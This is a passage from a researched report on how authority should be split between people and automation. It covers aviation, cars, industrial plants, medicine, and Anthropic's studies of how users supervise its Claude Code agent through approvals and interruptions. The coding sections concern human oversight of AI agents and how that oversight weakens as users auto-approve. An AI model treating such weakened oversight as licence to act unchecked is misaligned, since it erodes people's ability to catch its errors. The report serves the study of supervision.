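The pilot is equally skilled in both rows, but hesitation is more dangerous near V1, where a late stop may send the aircraft off the end of the runway. At low speed, a late stop uses up some spare runway.

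The result also depends on how often the sensor's alerts are real. If only 20% were real, the pilot would avoid a needless stop in 56% of alerts and add a late stop in 2%. Near V1, the pilot would then prevent a loss of 28 and cause a loss of 20, so the pilot should keep authority even there. A shortage of time therefore justifies giving the machine the final say only if the machine is also right often enough.

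Inagaki considered whether a better display could remove the need for the computer to decide. When an "engine failure" message appears, pilots should stop if they are below V1 and go if they are past it, and they sometimes misjudge which applies. A display showing "go" or "abort" would spare them that step. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray in 1999, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

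### Who starts the transfer of control

Someone or something has to start the transfer of control to the machine. Inagaki cites William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids, who objected in 1988 to leaving this to the person. People need help most when they are busiest, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for switching it on.

The experiments that Inagaki reviews had mixed results. In one, people handled several tasks at once more efficiently when they could decide for themselves when to automate one. In others, leaving the decision to them worked less well when the workload rose abruptly, and tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation when they should have. This pattern fits the time test, in that people can decide well when to get help if they see the need coming.

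People may also dislike a machine that takes control from them. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) considered such automation necessary for safety but thought it far from obvious that people would accept it. To study this, they asked participants to rate their trust in it. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) studied adaptive automation in process control. Managing faults in an industrial plant involves the same question of who should have authority as a decision on the runway.

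Inagaki describes a simulation in which Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. They compared three arrangements, in which the computer waited for the operator's approval, allowed a limited time for a veto, or acted and then informed the operator. Allowing a veto gave the shortest expected time to complete the task, but acting and then informing the operator put the least load on the operator's attention. These results depend on the reliability that the researchers assumed for people and machines.

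### Systems that act without waiting

Designers have given automation different amounts of authority over similar dangers, largely because the warning times differ. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes two airliner systems that only advise the pilot. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS) compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain.

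| System | Warning time | Who carries out the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach; the pilot should respond within 5 | Pilot |
| EGPWS | 40 to 60 seconds for a caution, 20 to 30 for a warning | Pilot |
| Collision warning in a car | A few seconds | Driver |
| Automatic ground collision avoidance in combat aircraft | Pull-up warning, then automatic action | Pilot, or the computer if the pilot does not respond |

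In the combat aircraft, the computer first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard enough, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre itself. The pilot therefore keeps authority while there is still time to pull up, and an unconscious or disoriented pilot doesn't have to do anything to be rescued. Inagaki's account describes how the system works but gives no count of aircraft saved or unnecessary manoeuvres, so it supports the logic of the design, not any particular success rate.

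Aegis, a defence system on warships, also adjusts the person's role to the time available. Operators can run it by hand, or let it prepare an attack and press the fire button themselves. In fully automatic mode, it defends the ship without operator action, because an operator might not finish the necessary steps in time.

A person who is warned in time may still make a bad decision. In July 2002 two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over southern Germany. One crew received a TCAS instruction to descend and the other an instruction to climb, but both descended. TCAS can't make pilots follow its advice. If it could, this collision would have been prevented, but pilots would also be unable to disregard the unnecessary advice it occasionally gives. As with the engine alert, the choice depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often pilots can tell.

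Sometimes a much smaller transfer of authority would be enough. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 responded immediately to a ground warning and applied full thrust, but they had forgotten that the speed brakes were still extended, and the aircraft crashed. They had time to make the main decision but not to catch this detail. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. It would not have had to override the pilots, since nobody wants speed brakes and maximum thrust together.

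Automation can also take over when the crew may be unable to fly. The Royal Australian Air Force describes an autonomous system that landed an aircraft safely in a real emergency after the cabin lost pressure, which can make pilots lose consciousness. One successful landing shows that such a system can work outside a test, but not how often it would.

### The number of decisions

A person who has enough time to review one decision may not have enough to review a thousand. If a proper review takes 30 seconds, a reviewer can handle at most 120 decisions an hour. At 600 an hour, the reviewer has six seconds for each and will miss more errors unless the errors are obvious.

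Delays start well before the reviewer reaches full capacity, because decisions don't arrive at even intervals. Inagaki mentions a 1978 model by Walden and Rouse that treats a pilot as a single server with a queue of events. In the simplest model of this kind, where both arrivals and review times are random, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = r/(1 − r) × average review time

where r is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With 30-second reviews and 60 decisions an hour, r is 0.5 and the average wait is 30 seconds. At 108 an hour, r is 0.9 and the average wait is four and a half minutes. The reviews themselves take no longer than before, but a decision that had to be made within a minute would now usually fail the time test.

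An organisation can respond by reviewing only some of the decisions. At 600 decisions an hour, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can check at most a fifth of them. If the reviewer checks a random fifth and catches 60% of the errors in it, the overall detection rate is 12%. The rate would be higher if the organisation could pick out the doubtful cases. It would be lower if the organisation sent only low-confidence cases to the reviewer and the automation's errors had high confidence scores.

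Designers can also limit the information a person receives during the critical seconds. If an engine catches fire during take-off, some aircraft delay the fire bell until they have climbed to about 400 feet or until about 25 seconds after V1. The pilot doesn't need to know about the fire to fly the first part of the climb, and the bell would distract from the information the pilot does need.

### What drivers choose in complex traffic

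The results so far concern what works better. People's own choices seem to go partly the other way, because drivers hand over less control when the road becomes more demanding. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), 29 people drove the same simulated route through a small town and along a motorway six times, switching adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked. They drove once normally and once while adding two-digit numbers aloud at each of three levels of complexity: 37 vehicles, 80 vehicles, and 80 vehicles with three zones of roadworks.

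| Driving environment | Share of driving time with cruise control on, not distracted | Share of driving time with cruise control on, distracted |
|---|---|---|
| 37 vehicles | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| 80 vehicles | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| 80 vehicles and roadworks | 43.3% | 41.7% |

Only the difference between the simplest and most complex environments was statistically significant. Participants said they avoided cruise control in town and where they had to brake often. Some said they used it to help them cope with the arithmetic, but distraction had no measurable effect on how long they kept it on or how often they activated it. People's accounts of how they use automation may therefore be unreliable.

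More than doubling the traffic made hardly any difference, and most of the fall came with the roadworks. These had a lower speed limit, and the cruise control didn't adjust to it, so drivers had to change the set speed themselves. The brake pedal also had no effect until drivers switched cruise control off with a button. They may have been avoiding an awkward control as much as a risky situation, so the result doesn't show that people generally want manual control when things get complicated.

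We also can't easily tell whether drivers chose well. Cars kept a steadier position in their lane with cruise control on, but in the most complex environment the difference was small enough to be due to chance. That fits the idea that drivers switched it off where it helped them least. However, because drivers decided when to use it, they probably had it on during the easier stretches, which would make it look better than it was. The study also didn't test how well people responded when cruise control failed.

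### When the situation is unfamiliar

Unpredictable change raises p, the automation's error rate, because the designers may not have provided for the new situation. Inagaki describes pilots who have set up the computer for an automatic landing on one runway when a strong wind forces them to use the opposite one. The approach to that runway passes over mountains and has no equipment for automatic landing, so the pilots must fly it themselves. They can because their training covers more situations than the automation does.

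But a higher p makes the person more useful only if they understand the new situation better than the machine does. An unfamiliar event can also lower d, especially after a long period of supervising.

heise online's *AI as boss* describes a 2024 business simulation in which time was not short. Researchers at Cambridge's business school had 344 people run a virtual car company. The participants were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. They made strategic decisions for each financial year, with more than 500,000 possible combinations per round, and tried to raise the company's market value without being dismissed by a virtual board. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the same game, and the researchers compared its results with those of the two best students and the two best managers.

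GPT-4o did better than the people on almost every measure, including product design and cost control. But the board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the students, because the model had pursued rapid growth and couldn't adapt when the simulation introduced shocks such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic. The best students had grown more cautiously and kept more room to adapt.

The researchers took this as a reason to keep people in charge. However, the managers made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board dismissed both sooner than it dismissed the students. The result is therefore better evidence for a cautious strategy than for keeping people in charge. Comparing one model with the best few of 344 participants is also weak evidence of how an ordinary person would have done.

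OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much more capable models, so GPT-4o's failure is weak evidence about what a current system would do. A new test would need shocks that were absent from the system's training data, because events that people call unexpected may already have appeared there.

### The rule that fast, routine decisions suit automation

Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, concludes that leaving people out of the loop works best for quick, standardised and frequent decisions in a well-defined context, where a mistake does little harm. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues need a person in or on the loop. Ivanov derives this from theory, including economics and operations management, and does not test it on data.

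The comparison of losses supports the rule in the cases the rule covers. When a mistake does little harm, having a person review decisions causes more loss than it prevents, even if the reviewer is good. But people often shorten the rule to "automate whatever is fast and routine", which leaves out the conditions about harm and context.

An engine failure near V1 and an unresponsive pilot flying towards a mountain are both rare and dangerous, yet the automation may still need final authority because the person cannot act in time. There are thus two separate reasons to leave a person out of a decision. Review may not be worth the effort, or there may be too little time for it to succeed. Ivanov's rule describes the first reason. Where the second applies, severe consequences make reliable automation more important, but they don't give the person more time.

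The condition about context matters just as much, because a decision that has been routine thousands of times can stop being routine. Suppose a system makes 600 decisions an hour and gets 2% of them wrong, or 12 an hour. If the situation changes and half its decisions become wrong, it makes 300 errors an hour. Nobody could review every decision, but a supervisor could check whether the conditions the system was built for still hold. A supervisor who checked every hour might find the change after 300 errors, and one who checked every ten minutes might find it after 50.

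That supervisor needs a real task and enough information to do it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, a 2014 paper on pilot control, argues that automating whenever feasible is a poor design rule and may damage people's ability to respond. It also warns against making people passive monitors while society still holds them responsible for the outcome. Someone who checks the customer complaint rate or the weather every ten minutes at least has something specific to look for and enough time to act on what they find.

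## Automation experience: how use changes the user's choices and skill

A supervisor's past experience affects how often they check a system and what they notice. That experience may be with the particular system, with automation in general, or with the task itself. For example, a commuter who has used the same lane-keeping car for three years may know which bend it handles badly and still be a mediocre driver.

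Each kind of experience should affect the losses differently. Expertise in the task helps a person recognise a wrong answer, so it should raise the detection rate d. Experience with one system shows the user where that system tends to fail, which also helps them catch errors, but it may lead them to stop checking. Experience with automation in general mostly affects what people expect of a system they haven't tried yet.

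Researchers have paid little attention to general experience with automation. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviews earlier work on familiarity, but that work concerns single products. Drivers who knew an automated driving system trusted it more and used it better. New customers of an online shop based their decisions only on their trust in it, while returning customers also considered its usefulness.

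### Trust weighed against self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray gave the best-known account of how people choose between automation and manual control, based on their early 1990s studies of operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant. In their account, people learn how far to trust automation by watching how well it works, and they use it to the extent that this trust exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves.

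Suppose one operator rates her trust in a system at 7 out of 10 and her own ability at 9, while another rates his trust at 5 and his ability at 3. On this account, she works by hand and he uses the automation, although she trusts it more. This would explain why trust predicts behaviour so poorly. When Patton pooled studies that had measured both trust in automation and reliance on it, the average correlation between the two was only a little over 0.1.

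Patton then ran three experiments in which people could switch an aid on or off. In the first, 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled up while also matching package codes. The aid flashed a message when a truck was ready, and was wrong about two trucks in every 15. Everyone tried the job with and without the aid before choosing. People who never chose the aid trusted it less and had more confidence in themselves than the others did, as Lee and Moray would predict.

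However, Patton asked for the ratings after people had chosen, to avoid influencing the choice. Someone who has just turned down an aid may rate it poorly to justify that decision. The result therefore shows that the ratings and the choice are associated, but not which causes the other.

Participants did worse on both tasks when the package task was harder, and they said it was more work. Yet they were about as confident as before and chose the aid about as often. Apparently they didn't notice how much worse they were doing, or didn't see it as a reason to get help.

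In the second experiment, 50 people had to work out which of several ships on a screen was hunting or shadowing their own. They were right 43% of the time with the aid and 26% without it. But people who did badly by themselves used the aid no more than people who did well (the correlation was 0.007). Use of the aid was somewhat related to the gap between people's trust in it and their self-confidence, but this fell just short of statistical significance.

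The third experiment used the same task with 86 people and a wider range of difficulty:

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Share of trials with the aid on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

The bottom two rows rise together, which looks like strong support for Lee and Moray, but the support looks weaker at the level of individual people. The correlation between use and the gap was 0.32, so the gap explains about 10% of the variation in who used the aid. Self-confidence alone predicted use nearly as well (−0.28), while trust alone explained only 1 or 2% of the variation. After Patton accounted for the number of ships, self-confidence still predicted use but trust did not.

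The evidence supports the account's claim about self-confidence better than its claim about trust. But people's self-confidence was only moderately related to how well they did without the aid, so choices based on it may not produce good results.

In the truck experiment, half the participants did the job by hand first and half used the aid first. Those who started by hand chose the aid more often later, although Patton had expected the opposite. The gap between trust and self-confidence was the same in both groups, so Lee and Moray's account can't explain the difference. Patton suggests that people who had struggled by hand could see more clearly how the aid helped them. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.04), but having trainees start by hand would be easy for a trainer to try.

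Patton's participants were new to both the task and the aid, so the experiments are much more informative about how people form a first opinion of automation than about how months of use change it.

### What a run of successes teaches

When users judge a system by its outcomes, they can count only the errors they notice. Suppose a system gets 2% of its decisions wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors sees it fail in 1.2% of decisions, while one who catches 15% sees it fail in 0.3%. Unless the missed errors come to light later, the second reviewer will think the system more reliable and see more reason to check it even less.

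An unbroken run of correct results is also weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. After 20 correct results in a row, the error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 correct results in a row.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule to study how such records affect people. When a part broke, such as an oxygen supply valve, the operator had to work out the cause, order the right repair and keep the air within limits by hand during the minute the repair took.

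The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. None had used the simulation before, so their only experience with it came from a training day and the experiment itself. They worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three had an aid in the middle three blocks, with a different degree of automation for each group. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones in a row. Manzey and colleagues had told participants that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

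| What the aid did | Average time to order the correct repair | Participants who got the diagnosis wrong when the aid did |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Longer than with any aid | 1 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out once the operator agreed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 students with an aid, 24 caught the error, so d, the share who caught it, is about 0.57. Almost everyone who worked by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the students were capable of it. The degree of automation made no significant difference to who accepted the wrong diagnosis, though with groups of 14 the study could easily have missed a real difference.

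Of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had stopped checking. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings contradicted the aid. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, whereas people who missed it moved on at their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues compare missing the error in this way to looking without seeing. An organisation that records only whether its reviewers open the relevant files would not detect it.

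Participants checked less as the blocks went on. They mostly dropped readings that were useful but not essential, and still looked at about 93.5% of the essential ones, which is closer to learning the job than to complacency. The exception was the hardest faults, where checking a diagnosis meant trying out controls as well as reading gauges. People whose aid also did the repairs skipped more of those steps than the others did.

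In the last block everyone worked by hand again. People who had used an aid now diagnosed faults faster than they had at the start, although the aid had been giving them the diagnoses. Perhaps they had been practising by checking those diagnoses, which uses much the same knowledge as making them. The groups who had continued to keep the oxygen within limits by hand got better at it, while the group whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse. The effect was weak, but it came from only two hours with the aid, and Manzey and colleagues think the loss could be larger in real jobs.

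### What one failure changes

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 other engineering students the most automated aid. For half of them it got the very first diagnosis wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. These are the participants who accepted the final wrong diagnosis:

| Earlier experience of the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Overall |
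|---|---|---|---|
| Had never failed | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 20.4% |
| Had failed once, at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 4.5% |

A single staged failure raised d, the share of errors users caught, from about 0.8 to about 0.95. With the illustrative values used earlier (2% of decisions wrong, with a loss of 1,000 each), that would cut the loss from uncaught errors from about 4 per decision to about 1, a reduction few design changes could match.

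The length of the successful run had no significant effect. Among people who had never seen a failure, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, the opposite of what complacency would cause. There were so few cases that this difference could easily be chance, and a two-hour run is weak evidence about how people treat a system that has worked for two years. But the result is a reason not to assume that every success makes people a little more careless.

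People who saw the early failure trusted the aid much less at first. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid went on working, but they didn't check less as it recovered. Over the whole session, they looked at 97.4% of the essential readings, compared with 92.0% for people who had seen no failure. A manager who relied on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the failure's effect on checking was fading.

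The table counts only wrong advice that people accepted, so it can't show whether the early failure also made them reject good advice, which would raise f. Failures were also obvious in the simulation, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. In a job where mistakes surface months later, or never, users won't get this lesson just by doing the work. They will need to get it some other way, for instance through training that includes failures.

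### Coding agents: from approving to interrupting

Some of the largest records of how people supervise automation over months of real work now come from coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit files, run programs and test the results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which puts the user in the loop. Users who turn on full auto-approval can still interrupt. They are on the loop if they watch the agent work and out of the loop otherwise.

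| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it stops. Experience here means experience with one system, so a user with 750 sessions may be a professional programmer or someone who has spent half a year building a hobby project.

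Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the second trend less weight, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since interruptions nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

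It's harder to tell whether experienced users supervise better. Users who approve every action can object by refusing one, but on auto-approval they can only object by interrupting, so interruptions would rise as people switched to auto-approval even if they objected as often as before. The two trends might also come from different people, since some experienced users may turn on auto-approval and never check the actions, while others keep approving by hand and interrupt more.

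Not every interruption catches a mistake, either. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people wanted to do the next step themselves. None of this is enough to calculate d, which would require knowing how many of Claude's errors the users missed.

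Users have good practical reasons to stop approving every step. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. If it contained ten actions and each approval took five seconds, approving them all would more than double its length, and few people would read the tenth request as carefully as the first. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, which is longer than the half-hour or so that Bainbridge gave as the limit for keeping effective watch.

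Claude also hands control back by stopping to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps only if Claude stops at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

### Human involvement in other uses of agents

Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have some form of human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

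The 73% probably includes people who were only on the loop, because "in some way" covers more than approving an action before it takes effect. The figure is also an upper bound, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. Anthropic found this when it checked the answers by hand, and also found that Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved. The 20-point difference between simple and complex tasks is more reliable than either figure alone, provided Claude overreported human involvement about equally often for both.

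Anthropic's simpler explanation for that difference is that complex tasks have more steps and people can't approve them all. It also suggests that experienced users may bring harder tasks, but it can't see how long API users have been using the system. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of this sample, or nearly 8,000 actions.

### How far to trust the coding data

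All these figures come from one company, which sells the product and used its own model to make many of the classifications. The company also concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. This may be right, but the study doesn't show it, because it doesn't compare how many errors people catch with and without that requirement.

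New users have to approve actions by default, and some may have wanted auto-approval from the first day but taken a while to find it. Their trust in Claude may not have changed.

The most serious problem with the auto-approval curve is that its later points include only people who kept using the product. The curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are unusual, and they may have differed from other users from the start.

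Dropout alone could greatly raise the share of users who auto-approve. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes. If 90% of the auto-approvers but only 30% of the others reach 750 sessions, 18 auto-approvers and 24 others remain, so the share of auto-approvers rises from 20% to 43%. The real explanation is probably a mixture of dropout and learning, and following the same individuals over time would separate the two.

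Coding is also unusually easy to supervise from a distance, because a programmer can run the tests and undo a bad change. Anthropic notes that when checking an answer takes as much skill as producing it, people may take longer to stop approving each step, or may not make that shift in the same way.

### Expertise in the task is a different thing

Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It rates how well each user seemed to understand the task, regardless of their history with the tool, so an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. It doesn't update the curves for auto-approval and interruptions.

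In a typical session, each instruction from a novice set off about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. Experts delegate more per instruction, as people with more experience of the tool also seem to. But much of the difference comes from the kind of work experts do. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and some other factors, each step up its five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

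More expert users also got better results. Novices met the strictest test of success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases, and the others did so in 5 to 7%. This fits the idea that people who know the task are better at spotting and correcting an agent's mistakes.

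However, Claude judged both the expertise and the success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that happened to go well might therefore make its user look more expert. Adjusting the figures for differences between tasks can't remove this problem.

If the pattern is real, people who know their field may both delegate more and stay with the tool longer. Some of the apparent effect of 750 sessions in the earlier study would then come from expertise that users already had. Neither study measures both expertise and experience with the tool in the same people.

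Outsiders can't easily check any of this because only Anthropic has the session records. Anthropic does cite an outside study, Sarkar (2025), which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. That finding also concerns expertise in the task, and accepting more code is an improvement only if the code is sound.

### Drivers after weeks of partial automation

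A car with partial automation steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. Even an experienced driver has to supervise the car and can't choose to approve its actions instead, but experience can change how well the driver supervises.

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Ten of them had a system that controlled the car's speed and kept it centred in its lane. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as when they first got the car. This is direct evidence of change within the same people, which the coding data lacks. But ten drivers is a very small sample, and signs of disengagement don't necessarily mean that drivers missed hazards.

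The broader research mostly compares driving with and without automation, rather than new users with experienced ones. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 such studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, but their mental workload was no different on average.

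The near-zero average change in workload is a little surprising, because automation is usually expected to make driving so easy that people stop paying attention. Individual studies had found lower workload, higher workload and no change. Vasta and Biondi point out that questionnaires, physiological measures and reaction tests of workload often disagree, so the average may conceal real differences. Drivers may also use their spare attention on their phones and end up about as busy as before, so a driver who reports an unchanged workload isn't necessarily watching the road.

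### Unaided skill after routine use

The strongest recent warning about lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

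Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). These doctors had each done thousands of examinations, so if the AI caused the drop, a few months of using it can reduce even highly experienced doctors' unaided detection.

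The study compares two periods and has no group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could explain the result. For example, the centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, and doctors find less when they are tired or hurried.

The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, which is also below the 28.4% the same doctors found before they had any AI. A loss of unaided skill might explain part of that drop, but so might a busier schedule or patients with fewer growths to find. It seems reasonable to treat the study as evidence that deskilling can happen quickly enough to be worth measuring, but not as an estimate of its size.

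A doctor who waits for the software to mark a growth gets less practice at deciding where to look. This might explain the loss of skill, and it is consistent with Manzey's experiment, in which people got worse only at the task the aid had done for them. Asking doctors to search each section before they switch the highlighting on might preserve the skill, but would make the examination longer.

### Whether experience takes people out of the loop

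Experience seems mainly to change how people supervise. Coders with long experience approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more, so their role shifts from in the loop towards on the loop. Drivers keep the same role but may pay less attention to it. People who have seen an aid fail keep checking it after their trust has begun to recover. None of the studies shows that experience itself leads people to stop supervising altogether, but studies of people at a keyboard or behind a wheel are poorly suited to finding those who leave the automation unattended.

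Whether experience with automation improves users' choices probably depends on what they find out about their own mistakes. A coder who lets an agent run too long often finds out within minutes, when a test fails. A driver who looks away from the road gets almost no such feedback. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in suddenly once in every 100 hours, and the driver is looking elsewhere 10% of the time. The two coincide about once in 1,000 hours, so someone who drives an hour a day could keep looking away this often for nearly three years, on average, before the car needed them at the wrong moment. Until then, each uneventful day would seem to the driver like evidence that looking away is fine.

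Years of use can't replace training or periodic retesting. Experience improves supervision when it includes failures that the user notices, and more reliable systems produce fewer such failures. A designer who wants experienced users to remain good supervisors may have to introduce failures deliberately, in a simulator or as harmless planted errors.

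## Safety-criticality: whether severe consequences call for a person

Many people would let a machine sort parcels but want a person to diagnose cancer or decide a prison sentence. Whether having a person decide makes serious decisions safer depends on what that person can do about the machine's errors and on the kind of harm involved.

Severity is how much harm an error does if nobody corrects it. A wrong dose of medicine can kill, so it is a more severe error than a film recommendation that wastes an evening.

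Checking decisions before they take effect matters more when errors can't be reversed afterwards. Suppose a wrong decision causes 1,000 units of harm if it stands but only 50 if someone reverses it. If people reverse 90% of the errors, the average harm per error is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145. If they can't reverse any, it is 1,000, so catching an error beforehand prevents almost seven times as much harm. A bank that can release a wrongly blocked payment may reasonably let the system act and have staff deal with complaints, but a surgeon can't rely on fixing mistakes afterwards. An organisation can also require approval only for irreversible actions, which made up under 1% of the AI agents' actions that Anthropic sampled.

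Who bears the harm also matters, because those who choose the arrangement are often not those who get hurt. With the illustrative values used earlier, a reviewer prevents a loss of 12 per decision and adds a loss of about 4. If the organisation pays for only a tenth of the harm from errors but for all of the reviewer's time and mistakes, the reviewer saves it 1.2 and costs it about 4. The organisation would then save money by removing the reviewer, even though everyone else would be much worse off.

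### What a higher cost of error changes

In the loss formula, a person prevents pdC, so if the cost of an error (C) becomes ten times larger, the person becomes ten times more valuable, but only for the errors that the person catches. This table keeps the automation's error rate at 2%:

| Cost of an uncorrected error (C) | Loss prevented if the person catches 60% of errors | If the person catches 5% | If the person catches none |
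|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 100 | 0 |

If the reviewer still adds a loss of about 4 per decision, someone who catches only 5% of the errors isn't worth including when an error causes a loss of 1,000, but is when it causes a loss of 10,000. So the idea that grave decisions call for a person is partly true, since high stakes can justify even a poor reviewer.

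However, a reviewer can be worth including without making the system safe. When an error costs 100,000, the automation alone loses an average of 2,000 per decision, and the poor reviewer reduces this only to about 1,900. An organisation that treats this reviewer as its main safeguard has hardly reduced the danger.

Higher stakes also tend to raise K, the cost of a wrong override. If K rises in step with C, and both become so large that review time hardly matters, the person is worth including when

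d > (1 − p)f/p × K/C

The break-even detection rate depends on how harmful a wrong override is relative to an uncorrected error, so making both ten times more harmful doesn't change it. If the person overrides 1% of correct decisions and a wrong override does a tenth as much harm as an uncorrected error, the person must catch about 5% of errors to break even, however serious the decision. If the two are equally harmful, the person must catch 49%.

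### Which tasks people say they would hand over

How much control people say they want to keep depends less on how severe the consequences are than one might expect. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, drew up 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading bedtime stories, and collected 992 usable responses from people in the United States recruited online. Each respondent rated one task and chose among four arrangements: the person does it alone, the person leads and AI helps, AI leads and the person helps, or AI does it alone.

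About half the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and the others imagined asking someone else to do it. These are the correlations between some of their ratings and how much they would hand over:

| What respondents rated | Doing the task themselves | Asking someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the machine's ability | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Trust that it would act in line with their interests and values | 0.48 | 0.52 |
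| Social skill that the task needs | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Creativity that the task needs | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Harm that a failure would do | Not significant | −0.11, not significant after correction |
| Enjoyment or meaning in doing the task | −0.10, not significant after correction | Not asked |

The correction allows for the 25 correlations that Lubars and Tan tested, some of which would look significant by chance. Trust in the machine's ability explains up to 35% of the variation in people's choices, while expected harm explains about 1%.

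This comparison probably makes trust look more important than it is. The same person rated the AI and chose the arrangement a moment later, so anyone with a generally favourable view of AI would score high on both. This doesn't inflate the link between harm ratings and the choice in the same way. Harm and trust also overlap in the answers about particular tasks. Respondents would hand over less of a cancer diagnosis than of a flu diagnosis (2.0 against 2.4, where 1 means no AI and 4 means AI alone). They thought a mistake about cancer would do more harm, but they also thought AI was less able to diagnose it. Each average rests on about five answers, too few to separate the two reasons.

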